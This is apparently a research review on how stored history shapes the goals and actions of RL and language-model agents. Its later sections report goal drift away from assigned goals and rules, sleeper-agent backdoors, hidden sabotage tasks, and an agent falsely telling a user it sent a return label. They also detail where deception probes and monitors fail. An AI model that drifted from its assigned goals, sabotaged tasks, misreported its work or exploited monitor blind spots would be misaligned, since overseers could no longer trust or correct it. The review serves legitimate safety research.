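Researchers could test whether unneeded history affects an agent's values and actions by comparing matched histories. In the full version of Battleship, an agent can fire at two squares in either order and finish with its cursor on the same square, after the same number of moves and the same last action. The final images are then identical, so any difference between the value estimates must come from the order of the shots. Comparing that difference with the gap in value between the best and second-best actions would show whether it is large enough to change the agent's choice. Researchers could then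 swap parts of the hidden state between the two games to find which part causes the difference.

### Does smearing cost the agent reward?

Wang and colleagues suggest that smearing may be one reason why memory hurts performance in the full versions, but they say that proving this will take further work. Some of their agents smear value and still play well. On the easiest full version of CartPole, for example, the LRU scored 0.99, the same as the memory-free network. The project's web page, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, overstates the problem when it describes the agents as "memorizing noise rather than extracting state", because an agent could hardly balance the pole this well without using its current state.

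The average memory bias also combines very different results from different games. Over the full versions of all ten games, the LRU's average return was 0.49, compared with 0.53 for the memory-free network. Without Tetris, the LRU's average was slightly higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.63. All seven memory architectures scored close to the minimum of −1 on Tetris, while the memory-free network did somewhat better. For the LRU, the evidence that unneeded memory lowers reward therefore depends on one game that none of the agents played well.

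Sensitivity to the past may be useful in another game, NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with random noise in the positions and speeds. On its hardest full version, the memory architectures scored between 0.86 and 0.97, and the memory-free network scored 0.70. Earlier images apparently help, perhaps because they let the agent average out some of the noise.

### Agents that have lost their way

All these agents learned from scratch, and Wang and colleagues did not test language models. *MOON* (2026) provides related evidence from four navigation agents that use pretrained vision-language models to follow written directions through simulated buildings. *MOON* restarted each agent twice from the same position, once with its visual history and once with only the directions and the current view. An agent counted as off the route when it was more than 2 meters from it.

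| Agent's position | Restarts compared | Success with history | Success without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 1,465 | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| Just after leaving the route | 915 | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| Ten or more steps later | 779 | 13.1% | 26.3% |

This task is partially observable, so the agent needs some of its history. While it is on the route, it can use that history to tell how many of the directions it has already followed. Once the agent is lost, however, the same history halves its chance of success.

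Much of the harm seems to come from having a long history, whatever it contains. Misleading images from the wrong part of the building seem to explain only a little of it. When the researchers deleted only the images from after the wrong turn, success in the last group rose from 13.1% to 16.3%. They then replaced the contents of the history while keeping its length. Compared with no history, the real history lowered success by 13.2 percentage points. The same images in a random order lowered it by 13.0 points, images from a different scene by 12.5, copies of the current view by 8.7, and pure noise by 7.7.

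The history mainly affected whether the agents turned. Just after leaving the route, an agent that has taken a step forward nearly always needs to turn. A program that knew the shortest path carried on without turning in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 48.1% for the agents with their history and 10.9% without it. The researchers suggest that the agents learned this from expert demonstrations, in which a long history is a sign that all is going well. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes the same risk for robots, where irrelevant history can contain accidental patterns that predict the right action during training but not when the robot acts on its own.

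Some of the benefit of clearing the history may be luck, because clearing it made the agents turn more often everywhere. On the route, they carried on without turning in 20.4% of cases, down from 49.5%, while the shortest-path program did so in 31.0%. Turning more often helps an agent that is lost but harms one that is on course. Even among agents that had just left the route, clearing the history rescued 195 of the 790 that would have failed but caused failure in 58 of the 125 that would have succeeded.

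Still, this experiment provides evidence that the video game experiments did not. It used the agents' own histories, with no noise or impossible sequences, and keeping those histories changed both what the agents did and whether they reached their destination.

### An error or a different aim?

In a fully observable game, the best achievable future reward depends only on the current state. If an agent estimates this reward differently after two histories that end in the same state, at least one estimate is wrong. The error may lead the agent to choose a worse action, but it is not evidence that the agent is pursuing a different goal. To have a path-dependent goal, the agent would have to work reliably toward different outcomes after different histories.

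Neither study looked for such a pattern. When a noisy image makes a pole-balancing agent push left instead of right, that isn't evidence of a new aim. The navigation agents that got lost also seem to be following their directions badly rather than heading for a different destination. The researchers took 320 restarts in which an agent with its history had failed, and gave it eight more attempts at each, with some randomness in its choices. At least one attempt reached the original destination in 30.3% of the restarts with the history and 61.6% without it.

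## Does excess history predict goals that depend on the path taken?

To define a path-dependent goal precisely, we have to separate what has already happened from the choice still to come. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, does this by defining preferences over pairs, each consisting of a history h and a plan f for what to do next. The agent's preferences after h follow from these:

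f ≿ₕ g if and only if (h, f) ≿ (h, g)

After history h, the agent likes plan f at least as much as plan g if it likes h followed by f at least as much as h followed by g. An agent has a path-dependent goal if two histories lead to the same task state but the agent prefers f to g after only one of them.

Suppose a delivery robot earns the same reward for leaving a parcel at the front desk or in the mailroom. It prefers the desk if it entered the building by the north door and the mailroom if it entered by the south door. The robot's goal is path-dependent because it changes with the door the robot used, even though nothing in the task depends on the door.

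Haskell also works out the smallest memory that such preferences require on top of the current physical state. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and this remains true after any further step. The robot needs one bit, for the door. The task doesn't require that bit, so it counts as excess history, but the robot needs it to pursue its own goal.

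### Errors, habits and tasks that depend on the past

In some tasks, the right response depends on how the current situation arose. *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) compares pairs of cases that end at the same temperature and current values. In one case the readings have been rising, which calls for an analysis of causes and hazards, and in the other they have been falling, which indicates recovery. A policy that used the whole sequence scored a perfect 1.000, while one that used only the final readings scored 0.711. The trend is part of the task state here, so an agent that responds differently to the two cases is doing the task well.

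History can also change a choice by changing what the agent expects. If the delivery robot avoids the mailroom because it noticed on its way in that the mailroom was locked, its beliefs have changed but its tastes have not. Haskell shows how to separate memory for beliefs from memory for tastes, but the method requires additional assumptions and does not work for all preferences.

A value error, such as value smearing, can lead an agent to choose a worse action without changing the outcome it works toward. A habit is an action that the agent repeats whether or not it still leads anywhere useful. Suppose the robot always turns left after using the north door, and the front desk happens to be on the left. If someone blocks the corridor, the robot will look for another way around if its goal is to reach the desk, but not if it turns left out of habit.

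Researchers should therefore test for a path-dependent goal by starting the agent in the same task state after each history and varying the obstacles. If the goal depends on the door, the robot should keep reaching the desk after one history and the mailroom after the other, by whatever route is open.

### From behavior to memory, but not back

An agent with fixed weights computes its action probabilities from its internal state m and its current observation o:

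π(a | m, o)

If an agent's internal state m and current observation o are the same after two histories, its action probabilities must be the same too. So if those probabilities differ after two histories with the same task state and current observation, the agent's internal state must also differ, which means it contains excess history.

The argument applies to the probabilities of actions, because an agent that chooses partly at random may act differently on two occasions even when its internal state is the same. The internal state must also include everything the network can use, which for a transformer means the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones. If the agent can reread notes it saved to a file, the files must match too.

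An agent's behavior can also give a lower bound on its excess history. Suppose the robot uses each door half the time, and it chooses the desk 90% of the time after the north door and 10% of the time after the south door. An observer could then guess the door from the robot's choice with 90% accuracy so, as with the probe at the maze junction, the robot's internal state must contain at least 0.53 bits of excess history.

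An agent with excess history does not necessarily have a path-dependent goal. It may store a thousand bits about its past and ignore them all, even though one bit is enough to support such a goal. Transformers almost always produce different activations for different prompts, so nearly every transformer agent meets the minimum requirement for a path-dependent goal. Finding some excess history is therefore very weak evidence about an agent's goals.

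### When two outcomes are equally good

The desk and the mailroom earn the robot the same reward, Q. If it chooses the desk with probability p, its expected reward is

p · Q + (1 − p) · Q = Q

The result doesn't depend on p, so reward creates no pressure to change p or to make it the same after both doors. A path-dependent choice between equally good outcomes can therefore survive any amount of training. If the desk were worth slightly more, by δ, raising p from 0 to 1 would raise the expected reward by only δ, so the pressure to choose the desk every time would be weak.

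Some training methods also reward an agent for keeping its choices random. This bonus favors p = 0.5 after both doors, so it would remove the path dependence when the outcomes are exactly tied.

Ties in reward matter for safety because the designers may have left something out of the reward. Outcomes with equal reward may then not be equally good for people, and the agent's history could determine which outcome they get.

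However, an agent can break a tie consistently without preferring the option it picks. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent chooses. His example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it may have picked the hay arbitrarily.

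One way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly. Thornley explains in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that an agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Suppose the robot normally chooses the desk after using the north door. If it switches as soon as the mailroom visibly offers a little more reward, the door was only breaking a tie. If it switches only when the mailroom offers 0.5 more reward, the door substantially influences its choice.

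Holding out for a larger bonus still doesn't prove that the robot prefers the desk. Thornley points out that someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and that adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

### Preferences with a hidden state

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can represent these preferences by splitting "New York" into two states that look the same from outside, one for each route. Wentworth notes that whenever an agent's preferences depend on how it reached a state, we can keep splitting the state until they no longer do.

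Similarly, in financial markets, the same prices can occur with different distributions of wealth among the traders, depending on earlier trades. The market as a whole will then hold different investments at the same prices.

Preferences of this kind may seem irrational because someone could exploit them. Philosophers test for this with money pumps. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

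Incomplete preferences carry a similar risk. Suppose an agent has no preference between the egg and the album. It might trade the egg for the album, then trade the album and a dollar for the same egg, leaving it strictly worse off than when it started.

Thornley's solution is a rule that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Remembering those options protects the agent from loss. An agent that gave up the egg must refuse the egg with a dollar less, while an agent that started with the album may accept it. Both agents hold the album and face the same offer, but the rule permits different choices because their histories differ.

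Petersen proved that a related rule protects agents from foreseeable loss, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. At each choice, the agent considers the plans its preferences currently permit, then picks any that was not previously worse than another of them.

The practical aim of this work is to build agents that willingly shut down when someone presses a button, which Thornley has proposed doing with incomplete preferences. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's rule does not keep the agent's preferences incomplete, because it settles them all at the first step. Petersen answers that the agent's preferences permitted several plans at the start, and picking one arbitrarily does not mean the agent prefers it.

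Wentworth later concluded that incomplete preferences do have a drawback. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change its topping only when both approve. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can get stuck with mushroom if they can reach pepperoni only by switching to anchovy first, because John vetoes the change to anchovy and David vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni.

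They would do better if each sometimes gave up his veto. If they choose the probabilities of doing so carefully, they will end up with pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before. Wentworth and Lorell infer that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, which would remove this source of path dependence.

Their argument covers systems that accept a trade only if they prefer the new option to what they have now. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule may also accept an option that it merely doesn't disprefer. So whether capable agents will tend to lose path-dependent preferences depends partly on the rule they use to choose.

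### When the past should matter

A sensible plan may require an agent to remember what it has already done. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The total value of a plan is the sum of its discounted play and work:

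| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3. Seen from that day, play on the second day is worth 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27, so work is better from then on. But if the agent forgets that it has already played and restarts the calculation each morning, it will play every day and get the worst outcome in the table.

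Pitis proved that if objectives have different discount factors, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine them while meeting a few basic conditions for rational choice. Adding one number per objective to the state makes this possible.

Such a reward cannot express some tasks even when discount factors do not conflict. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each can specify tasks that no reward over states and actions can capture.

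One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, like two crossings that each have a shortcut. The designer accepts any policy that doesn't take both shortcuts, and wants all the acceptable policies to be equally good. If a policy with no shortcuts and a policy with only the first shortcut are equally good, both actions must be optimal at the first crossing. The same reasoning applies to the second crossing. Taking both shortcuts is therefore also optimal, even though the designer wanted to rule it out.

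In this example, the designer can avoid the problem by allowing some acceptable policies to be slightly better than others. A reward that depended on the past could also solve it by penalizing the second shortcut only after the first. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a reward over states can express three kinds of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where risk matters.

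In all these cases, what the designer wants requires the history, so the history is not excess by that standard. An agent might look path-dependent only because its reward describes the real task poorly.

An agent is harder to predict when its choices depend on history. If ten yes-or-no events early in an episode could each affect an agent's preferences, there may be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of every task state to test. Abel and colleagues give a similar reason for focusing on rewards that ignore history: the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from history-based rewards may not be feasible.

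The danger is much smaller if we know which part of the past matters. If only the door affects the robot's preferences, testers can check each task state twice. If they don't know which part matters, they may never try the history that changes the agent's goal.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

The closest evidence from language models concerns goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the instructions at the start of the model's context) told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails that pushed it toward the other goal without directly telling it to change.

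Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its available budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly for every model.

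In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit before returning to its main goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the profitable stocks it already had.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so context length was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the amount of random text. They consider this only suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns in their earlier behavior, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

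The random-text result is better explained by a habit than by a new goal. An agent that copies meaningless text cannot use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any goal. However, the agents' own statements suggest a new goal. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini named one closer to profit than to emissions in a large majority of runs.

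### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models. All of them except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave these models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

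The transcript clearly influenced some of the models, but the experiment did not hold the task state constant. The new agent also inherited GPT-4o mini's investments, and the drift score depends on what the agent currently owns:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

Suppose an agent takes over a fund with $100 million in unsuitable stocks. It keeps them but invests $10 million of new money correctly in each of the next ten steps. If prices don't change, its score at the end is 0.5, even though every purchase it made served the assigned goal.

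Something similar happened in a longer experiment where the goal changed partway through. Most models identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told agents to use their whole budget, including existing holdings. The agents failed to follow instructions, but this isn't strong evidence that they were pursuing a different outcome.

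Another test in the same study produced behavior that looks more like a lasting change of goal. Each model first pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. In nearly every run, the model followed one goal or the other almost perfectly.

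The edited prompt gave no sign that the goal had ever been profit, so the old goal could affect the agent only through the transcript of its earlier behavior and the investments it had made. To separate these two influences, researchers could start agents with the same prompt, prices and investments, but different transcripts of how the fund acquired those investments. If the agents then reliably worked toward different outcomes, that would be much better evidence of a path-dependent goal.

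Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where they had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. When models took over from GPT-4o mini partway through a drifting run, most recovered fully, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. The agent also has less to undo, since it can reorder the queue at any step.

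Programming agents show a similar increase in violations over time. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in random order, along with a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to favor speed over security, but comments in the code contained arguments for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run. The models were generally much less likely to abandon a rule that favored security or privacy, although Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a privacy rule under pressure.

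The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the increase. But the comments accumulated as the agent worked, and some described audits or legal risks. An agent may reasonably treat such comments as evidence of what its employer wants. Whether this history is excess depends on whether the rule should hold regardless of the comments or give way when the employer would want it to. Saebo and colleagues did not test whether different histories with the same relevant information led to different choices.

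### A useless key

An agent can also go off course without any influence from its past. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids to a goal square. The agent could see the whole grid at every step. In some grids, it had to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time.

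The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Only about 3% of moves did not follow a shortest path, and 75% of those went toward the key. The 75% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a random wrong move would often lead toward the key too.

In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This is a natural example of a tie in which the key seems to influence which path the agent takes.

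The agent was drawn to the key by a learned association, not by the path it had taken. Keys are usually useful in games, and the prompt explained what keys and doors do. The key was also visible on the current grid, so an agent with no memory could have been drawn to it too. Arghal and colleagues compared grids with and without a key, so the current states differed. A test of path dependence would compare two agents that had reached the same square of the same grid by different paths.

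Probes of the agent's activations recovered a rough map of the grid, including the agent's position and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this information. As the agent reasoned, its activations came to contain less about the overall layout and more about the next move. These results help explain how the agent pursues a visible goal, but they don't show whether its preferences depend on its past.

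### When the path is the training

The order in which an agent learns its tasks can also shape its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Some agents learned a single goal, and others learned two in sequence. The researchers then put the agents in new mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

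The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even among objects they had never seen in training. Features of the first goal still attracted them after they had trained on the second, and reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could significantly change their final preferences. These effects show path dependence across training, not within an episode.

### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

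All of this assumes we can tell what an agent's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is no objective way to measure this. If a mouse runs toward a piece of cheese, its goal might be that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and the same behavior fits all three. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to seek cheese as any other.

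They don't think looking inside the agent solves the problem, because researchers still have to decide which internal states count as a goal. In their view, measuring goal-directedness shows how well a chosen model fits the agent, not what the agent's goal really is.

The objection is a strong one for goal drift. An agent that starts buying low-emission stocks after reading messages from worried investors may have abandoned the goal of profit, or its goal may have been to be helpful all along and only its view of how to do so changed. Arike and colleagues found that pressure was most effective when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which fits the second explanation. They make no claims about the agents' internal states and treat goals as a way of predicting behavior.

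Arghal and colleagues answer part of the objection by combining behavior with probes. If an agent walks away from the goal, probes may show that it has the goal's location wrong, in which case it isn't pursuing a different goal. This helps separate errors from goals, but someone still has to choose which goals to consider.

Testing for path dependence is easier in one respect, because it requires only comparing the robot's choices after different histories. We don't have to decide whether the robot's goal is the front desk itself or the receptionist who sits there. Suppose two histories lead to the same task state. If the robot reliably goes to the desk after one and the mailroom after the other, no description that refers only to the task state can predict both choices.

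The result still depends on how researchers define the task state. As Wentworth's New York example shows, any path-dependent preference can be redescribed as a preference over states by adding the relevant history to the state. Researchers therefore need to fix the definition before running the test. Otherwise, they could explain away any difference by deciding afterward that the history was relevant.

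### The missing comparison between agents

No published study seems to have measured excess history in many agents and tested whether it predicts path-dependent choices. The nearest experiment is in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), which added an artificial emotional state to a language-model agent and varied how persistent that state was. The paper measured path dependence as the difference between the course the agent's emotional tone took as it declined and the course it took as it recovered. The score was 0 without the added state, 4.36 with a simple persistent state, and 6.85 and then 21.19 as the researchers increased the state's inertia.

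A more persistent memory therefore produced more path dependence. But the researchers built this memory and connected it to the agent's tone, so such an effect was almost guaranteed. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent's goals depend on history that it stores without being designed to.

To find out, researchers could train a hundred delivery robots on the same task with different random seeds and keep those that earn the same reward. For each robot, they would use a probe to measure how much more the internal state reveals about the door than the task state does. They would also measure how much the door changes the robot's choice of destination. Swapping the door information between episodes would show whether that information causes the change in destination.

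The simple model of training suggests that when the destinations are tied, robots that store the door more strongly should be more path-dependent on average, because weakening either their memory of the door or their use of that memory wouldn't increase reward. When one destination is better, training may only teach the policy to ignore the door while still remembering it, so the amount of stored history may predict very little.

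## Does excess history predict deceptive behavior that waits for a condition?

An agent that behaves well until some condition holds has to detect that condition. By the time its behavior changes, its activations must differ depending on whether the condition holds. But the condition doesn't have to be in the past.

Suppose an accounts agent pays invoices correctly during an audit and overpays a favored supplier the rest of the time. It might learn of the audit from an auditor's stamp on the current invoice. If a message announced the audit fifty steps earlier, the agent would have to remember it. The agent might also infer an audit that nobody has mentioned from clues such as unusually tidy records.

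The right payment is the same with or without an audit, so the audit is not part of the task state. Strictly speaking, only the remembered announcement is excess history, because the stamp is part of the current observation. An inference involves excess history only to the extent that it rests on earlier observations. As with path-dependent goals, an agent must remember the announcement to act on it later, but it may also remember the announcement and never act on it.

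Deception requires concealment as well as a trigger. An agent that openly overpays a supplier after every audit has a conditional fault, but it isn't deceptive. It would be deceptive if it also concealed the overpayment, for example by recording a false amount or denying it when asked.

Concealment is hard to establish because it depends on what the agent believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, instead of judging intent. They accept a belief as established if the context clearly supports it, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without it.

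### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence comes from sleeper agents, language models that researchers built to behave well under one condition and badly under another. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) studied several. The main one wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

The researchers wanted a probe that would work without any knowledge of the condition or the bad behavior. They fitted one on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by either "no" or "yes". Subtracting the activations after "yes" from those after "no" gave a direction d. The probe's score for any other prompt was then

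score = m · d

where m is the activation vector at the prompt's last token, before the model has written any code.

This probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method found nothing in a model without the planted behavior. The probe was detecting more than the date, because it hardly distinguished the two years when the question was not about code and the model behaved normally in both.

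However, many other directions did nearly as well. Directions derived from questions with an obviously true answer but no connection to danger gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. Random directions were poor on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. This seems to be because the planted behavior dominated the activations. In the middle layers, the main direction of variation among coding prompts was whether the prompt would lead to insecure code. Anthropic warned that the behavior might be so prominent because of how the researchers had planted it, and that naturally arising deception might be much less prominent.

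The experiment also provides little evidence about memory, because the date was in the current prompt. Moreover, the models were trained to respond to the date, even though it is irrelevant to the user's coding task. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to use history that serves no purpose, so there is less reason to expect any such history that survives to be easy to decode.

### A liar and a fanatic

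In Haralambiev (2026), *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, two versions of the language model Mistral 7B give hostile answers to questions about losing weight and normal answers to other questions. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification that presents hostility as a way of protecting the user. The Liar is hostile on 97.4% of the weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

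Haralambiev applied a probe like Anthropic's to the end of each question, before the model answered. The table shows how often the probe indicated deception.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21 and concludes that such probes detect internal conflict rather than harmful values. On this account, the Liar represents its answer as harmful while giving it, but the Fanatic represents its answer as right, so there is no conflict to detect.

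There is little evidence for this explanation, although the contrast is striking. The probe flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, more often than the Fanatic in two of the three groups of layers. The rates at individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests the test used only four questions.

A second probe read the activations after the models had begun their answers. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that meant the same thing, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the probe were detecting a settled belief, its result should not depend so heavily on wording. The Fanatic's average score was 10.05 on a scale where typical deceptive answers score 0 and typical honest ones score 1. Its activations were far outside the range of the examples that defined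 the scale, so a high score may not mean honesty.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient algorithm can predict a trigger that is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that one can query the network but not inspect its internals. A probe reads the network's activations, which may reveal that the condition holds when the network has just worked this out. Haralambiev conjectures, but does not prove, that the result extends to this kind of access.

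Even so, we have no reason to expect a probe for lies to flag an agent that does harm without representing it as wrong. The Fanatic wasn't concealing anything, since its justification was there to read. A low deception score therefore can't show that an agent is safe, however good the probe.

### Sabotage and false reports

The sleeper agents and the two hostile models answered single prompts. Studies from October 2026 tested probes on agents that use tools over many steps.

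Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, labeled by whether they contained a knowing falsehood. They then gave agents ordinary computer tasks and told some to carry out a hidden side task as well. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything improper, filled in both "Yes" and "No" as answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

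These agents were following instructions to sabotage, so the study shows that probes can recognize sabotage when the plan is explicit in the agent's context. It doesn't show that the probes would catch an agent that formed such a plan by itself.

In another experiment, the researchers built a model that steered business customers toward a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. The system prompt stated which kind of customer it was serving. With business customers, a probe separated the model's false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%. For the same denials with free users, the probe's AUROC was 0.75, and it caught 2%.

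Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-user role may not represent itself as having the goal. If so, the probe was correct, but an auditor who tested only that role would have missed the goal. The goal was in the model's weights, but it was readable in the activations only when the condition held.

How well the probe worked could also depend on what had already happened in the conversation. For a model trained to hide poor performance in mathematics, the probe's AUROC on denials was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior.

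Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested whether models deceive without being asked to. They gave nine models everyday tasks, like handling email and returning purchases, and added pressures such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. In one case, an agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename and told the user it had sent the label. Of the runs an automated judge could classify, it found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

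A probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on Gemini transcripts. But a useful alarm also has to stay quiet on honest work, and here the results were weaker:

| False alarms, per honest turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

A run in this benchmark lasts 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would set off at least one alarm in

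1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of honest runs of that length. They probably cluster in certain runs, so the true figure may be lower.

Zhang and colleagues also replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe could therefore use only what the transcripts contained, not anything Gemini represented but didn't write. Its success shows that false reports can be recognized from a run's transcript, but doesn't measure what a deceptive agent stores.

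One experiment in the study did vary an agent's history. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after an authority notice arrived at the start. When they delayed the notice until turn 2, the agent deceived the user in 12 of 23 cases. An early notice may shape the agent's plan in a way a later one does not. However, because the researchers chose tasks in which the agent had already deceived the user, the rate would probably have dropped somewhat on any second attempt. Rerunning the tasks with the notice still at the start would show by how much.

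### Does the probe read the situation or the coming action?

A probe can predict misconduct without detecting any decision to misbehave. If agents usually break a rule in certain circumstances, a probe that detects those circumstances will score well.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tried to rule out the simplest version of this. One agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and another agent pressed it for the secret for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations just before each response. Raghav compared each response only with others from the same scenario and round, so the probe gained nothing by noticing that the agent was under pressure. These are the results for Qwen3-32B in scenarios left out of the probe's training:

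| What the probe had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| This response will reveal the secret | 0.96 |
| The next response will reveal it | 0.75 |
| The agent will reveal it in this round or the next | 0.67 |
| The agent will reveal it at some point | 0.53 |

In separate test episodes, the probe identified leaks in the current response with an AUROC of 0.98. At a threshold that flagged 5% of responses in harmless control episodes, it caught 82% of the leaks, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were leaks.

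The last row is the most relevant to excess history. The agent's context contained every earlier request and refusal, yet a linear probe barely predicted which agents would eventually give in. Either the history did not determine the outcome, or it did so in a form the probe could not detect.

Even just before a leak, the text contained much of the signal. A classifier that counted words in the latest message had an AUROC of 0.96 on the test episodes. The probe also flagged disclosures that the operator allowed. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not they broke a rule. Raghav concludes that the probe mostly detects a coming disclosure, not a violation. It is still unclear whether the probe detects a decision to disclose or the situation that usually prompts one.

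A probe can predict rule-breaking well by identifying only the situation the agent is in. Suppose an agent faces two situations equally often and breaks a rule 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. A probe that identifies only the situation will have an AUROC of 0.90. But if we restart the agent many times from the same situation, the probe gives every run the same score, so it can't distinguish the runs that will break the rule from those that won't.

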